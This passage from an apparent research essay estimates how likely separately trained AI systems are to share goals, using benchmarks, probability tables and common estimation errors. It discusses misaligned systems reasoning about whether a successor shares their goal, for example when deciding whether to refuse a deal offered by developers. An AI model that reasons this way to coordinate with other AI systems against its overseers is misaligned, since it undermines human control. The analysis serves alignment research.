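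This estimate may be too high, judging by measured agreement between models. *Deep Value Benchmark* (2025), which tests whether models generalise deep values or shallow preferences, found that models from different developers agreed 72.2% of the time. For the estimate's average agreement to fall to about that level, shared causes would have to settle only nine features instead of 15. If the other 11 varied separately, the probability of a match would be 0.04%. But the benchmark's questions are not a random sample of what a system cares about, and generalising from a preference is different from having it. The measured agreement is therefore a reason to lower the bottom of the range, but only a weak reason to replace the estimate.

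### Three pairs of systems

The same model can describe pairs of systems that share more or less of their history. The inputs below are assumptions, chosen so that pairs with more shared history have more features determined by shared causes. The third pair might come from developers who used different text and worked out their methods separately.

| | Successive models from one developer | Two developers with similar methods | Little shared history |
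|---|---|---|---|
| Features settled by shared causes | 18, at 99% agreement | 15, at 98% | 5, at 90% |
| Features left to chance, at 50% | 2 | 5 | 15 |
| Average agreement | 94% | 86% | 60% |
| All 20 match | 21% | 2.3% | 1 in 55,000 |

To see which input matters most for each pair, we can change one at a time and recalculate the probability that all 20 features match:

| Change | Successive models | Similar methods | Little shared history |
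|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer features left to chance | 82% (none) | 8.9% (three) | 0.03% (ten) |
| More features left to chance | 2.7% (five) | 0.3% (eight) | 1 in 320,000 (eighteen) |
| Less agreement on settled features | 9.9% (at 95%) | 0.6% (at 90%) | 1 in 1,048,576 (at 50%) |
| Chance features linked in groups of up to five | 42% | 37% | 7.4% |
| Chance features lean 90/10 the same way | 56% | 27% | 3.0% |

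For successive models, the result depends most on how many features are left to chance. The evidence on this is weaker than it looks. *Deep Value Benchmark* found 76.84% agreement between models from the same developer, and *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* also found that models express more similar values within a developer than between developers. But the same-developer pairs that *Stress-Testing Model Specs* describes are from a single generation, such as GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) found that successive releases in a family had divergent value profiles, which it attributed to repeated training and alignment updates. This is a reason to think that at least some features are left to chance.

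Developers can also change this input on purpose, and changing the training data between generations is only one way to do it. One reader of Redwood Research's post on deals proposes varying every free choice in the training that shapes a model's character and regenerating all the data for that training, while keeping only the broad target the same. A more expensive option is to borrow a structurally different method, perhaps from another company. If such changes left five features to chance instead of two, the match probability would fall from 21% to 2.7%. The same reader warns that forcing so many changes on a developer might increase overall risk, and prefers training deliberately different systems only to study scheming.

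For two developers with similar methods, links between the uncertain features have the largest effect, followed by a common lean. A lean is easy to overlook because a feature can seem arbitrary and still come out the same way everywhere. *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (2026) studied what models answer when asked for something random, such as a number. Models slightly favour some answers before post-training, which then concentrates their choices on those answers. The answers one family of models favoured predicted which ones a separately developed family would settle on. The researchers couldn't identify the early favourites when the range of possible answers was large, as with random colour names. If goals behaved like the models' choices of random numbers, some features that seem left to chance would be shared.

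The estimate may also depend on model size. *Do LLMs Have Values?* reports that the most capable models have similar values across families, while smaller models' values vary widely. This would favour a higher estimate for leading developers than for developers of small models.

When systems share little history, links and leans again matter most, but both are harder to justify. The models that settled on the same random answers had all learned from human language. Systems without that common source would need another reason to lean the same way. Without one, the match probability stays very small, and even strong links leave it below 10% if the 15 features form three separate groups.

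### What a system should expect once it knows its own goal

An observer who doesn't know either system's goal should use the match probability. A system that knows it has goal g should instead use the probability that another run also produces g. If the two runs' goals are independent draws from the same known distribution, that probability is p(g), the share of runs that produce g. The match probability is the average of p(g) over the systems that training produces.

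Suppose half of all training runs produce one common goal, and the other half are spread evenly over 500 rare goals, each with a probability of 0.1%. Two randomly chosen systems then have about a 25% chance of sharing a goal, but the chance for a particular system depends on which goal it has. A system with the common goal has a 50% chance of matching another system, while one with a rare goal has a 0.1% chance.

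A commenter on Redwood Research's post warns against averaging over very different worlds when we can tell them apart, and gives two imaginary AIs as an example. One wants to conquer the universe, harvest all its energy and create replicas of human minds so that it can answer lots of queries correctly. It can probably deduce that the next model will want the same, because the goal has an obvious connection to how developers train such systems. The other wants every chimpanzee to have six fingers on its right hand and four on its left, and probably can't expect the next model to share that goal. The commenter thinks the first type is more likely, but not likely enough to make up most cases.

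Using the average can lead to the wrong answer to a practical question. In the earlier example of a deal, CoCo-Q was better off refusing if the chance that its successor shared its goal was above 12.5%. Only the systems with the common goal would refuse, and the half with rare goals would accept. Judging by the average of 25%, all of them would refuse.

A goal that looks odd to people may be common among training runs, as Hubinger expects of misaligned goals. A system also can't infer that its goal is common just because the goal seems simple. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) points out that a preference for simplicity can make a given goal as likely or unlikely as you like, depending on the language used to describe goals. The system would need to know what is simple for the training process that produced it. Even if the goal is common, the systems that have it want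 the same outcome only if the goal isn't indexical, meaning that it isn't defined by reference to the system that has it.

A system with an odd goal may still have some reason to expect a successor trained the same way to share it, because the system may not know how training works. Suppose that, like the uncertain observer described earlier, it sees a 5% chance that its training recipe produces the same goal every time. If learning its own goal doesn't change that estimate, that possibility alone gives it about a 5% chance of a match.

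### Errors that spoil an estimate

The easiest mistake is to count a shared cause twice. Agreement measured between existing models already includes the effects of their common text, copied methods and similar targets. If real systems agreed on each of the 20 features 82% of the time, and the features varied independently, the probability of a match on all of them would be 1.9%. An analyst who then raised the agreement to 98% because the systems share training data would get 67%. One sign of this error is an estimate that predicts more agreement than tests of the same systems find. Another can be a list of causes in which "common text" and "common characters learned from text" each add to the total.

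Another mistake is to treat runs with different seeds as if they came from different developers. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), variation between such runs was about twice as large as the uncertainty usually quoted for a test score. But no number of repeated runs can show what happens when another developer chooses different data and methods. A claim about rival systems may be making this mistake if all its evidence comes from one training recipe.

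Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and take ordinary noise for an effect of the developer. After statistical adjustment, *Deep Value Benchmark* found that pairs of models from the same developer agreed 3.6 percentage points more often than other pairs (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 6.8). Without repeated training runs of each recipe, researchers can't easily tell how much of such a small gap would remain after retraining.

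People who assume independence usually arrive at a tiny probability by multiplying many others together without checking whether they are linked. The same assumption can make a group of systems look more varied than it is. *The polarity problem* describes a scenario in which each superintelligent system has a 10% chance of being aligned, and concludes that about 10% of a large population would be aligned. The chance that at least one of ten systems is aligned is 65% if they are independent, but only 10% for any number of systems if a shared recipe makes them all succeed or fail together.

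The standard for a match can also change partway through an estimate, often because the evidence is about "similar" values and the conclusion is about "the same" goals. For two developers with similar methods, the model gives a 2.3% chance of agreement on all 20 features but a 41% chance of agreement on at least 18. Links between features also matter much less under the looser standard. If the five uncertain features either all match or all differ, the chance rises from 41% to only 50%. Writing the required number of features beside each figure makes any switch easy to spot.
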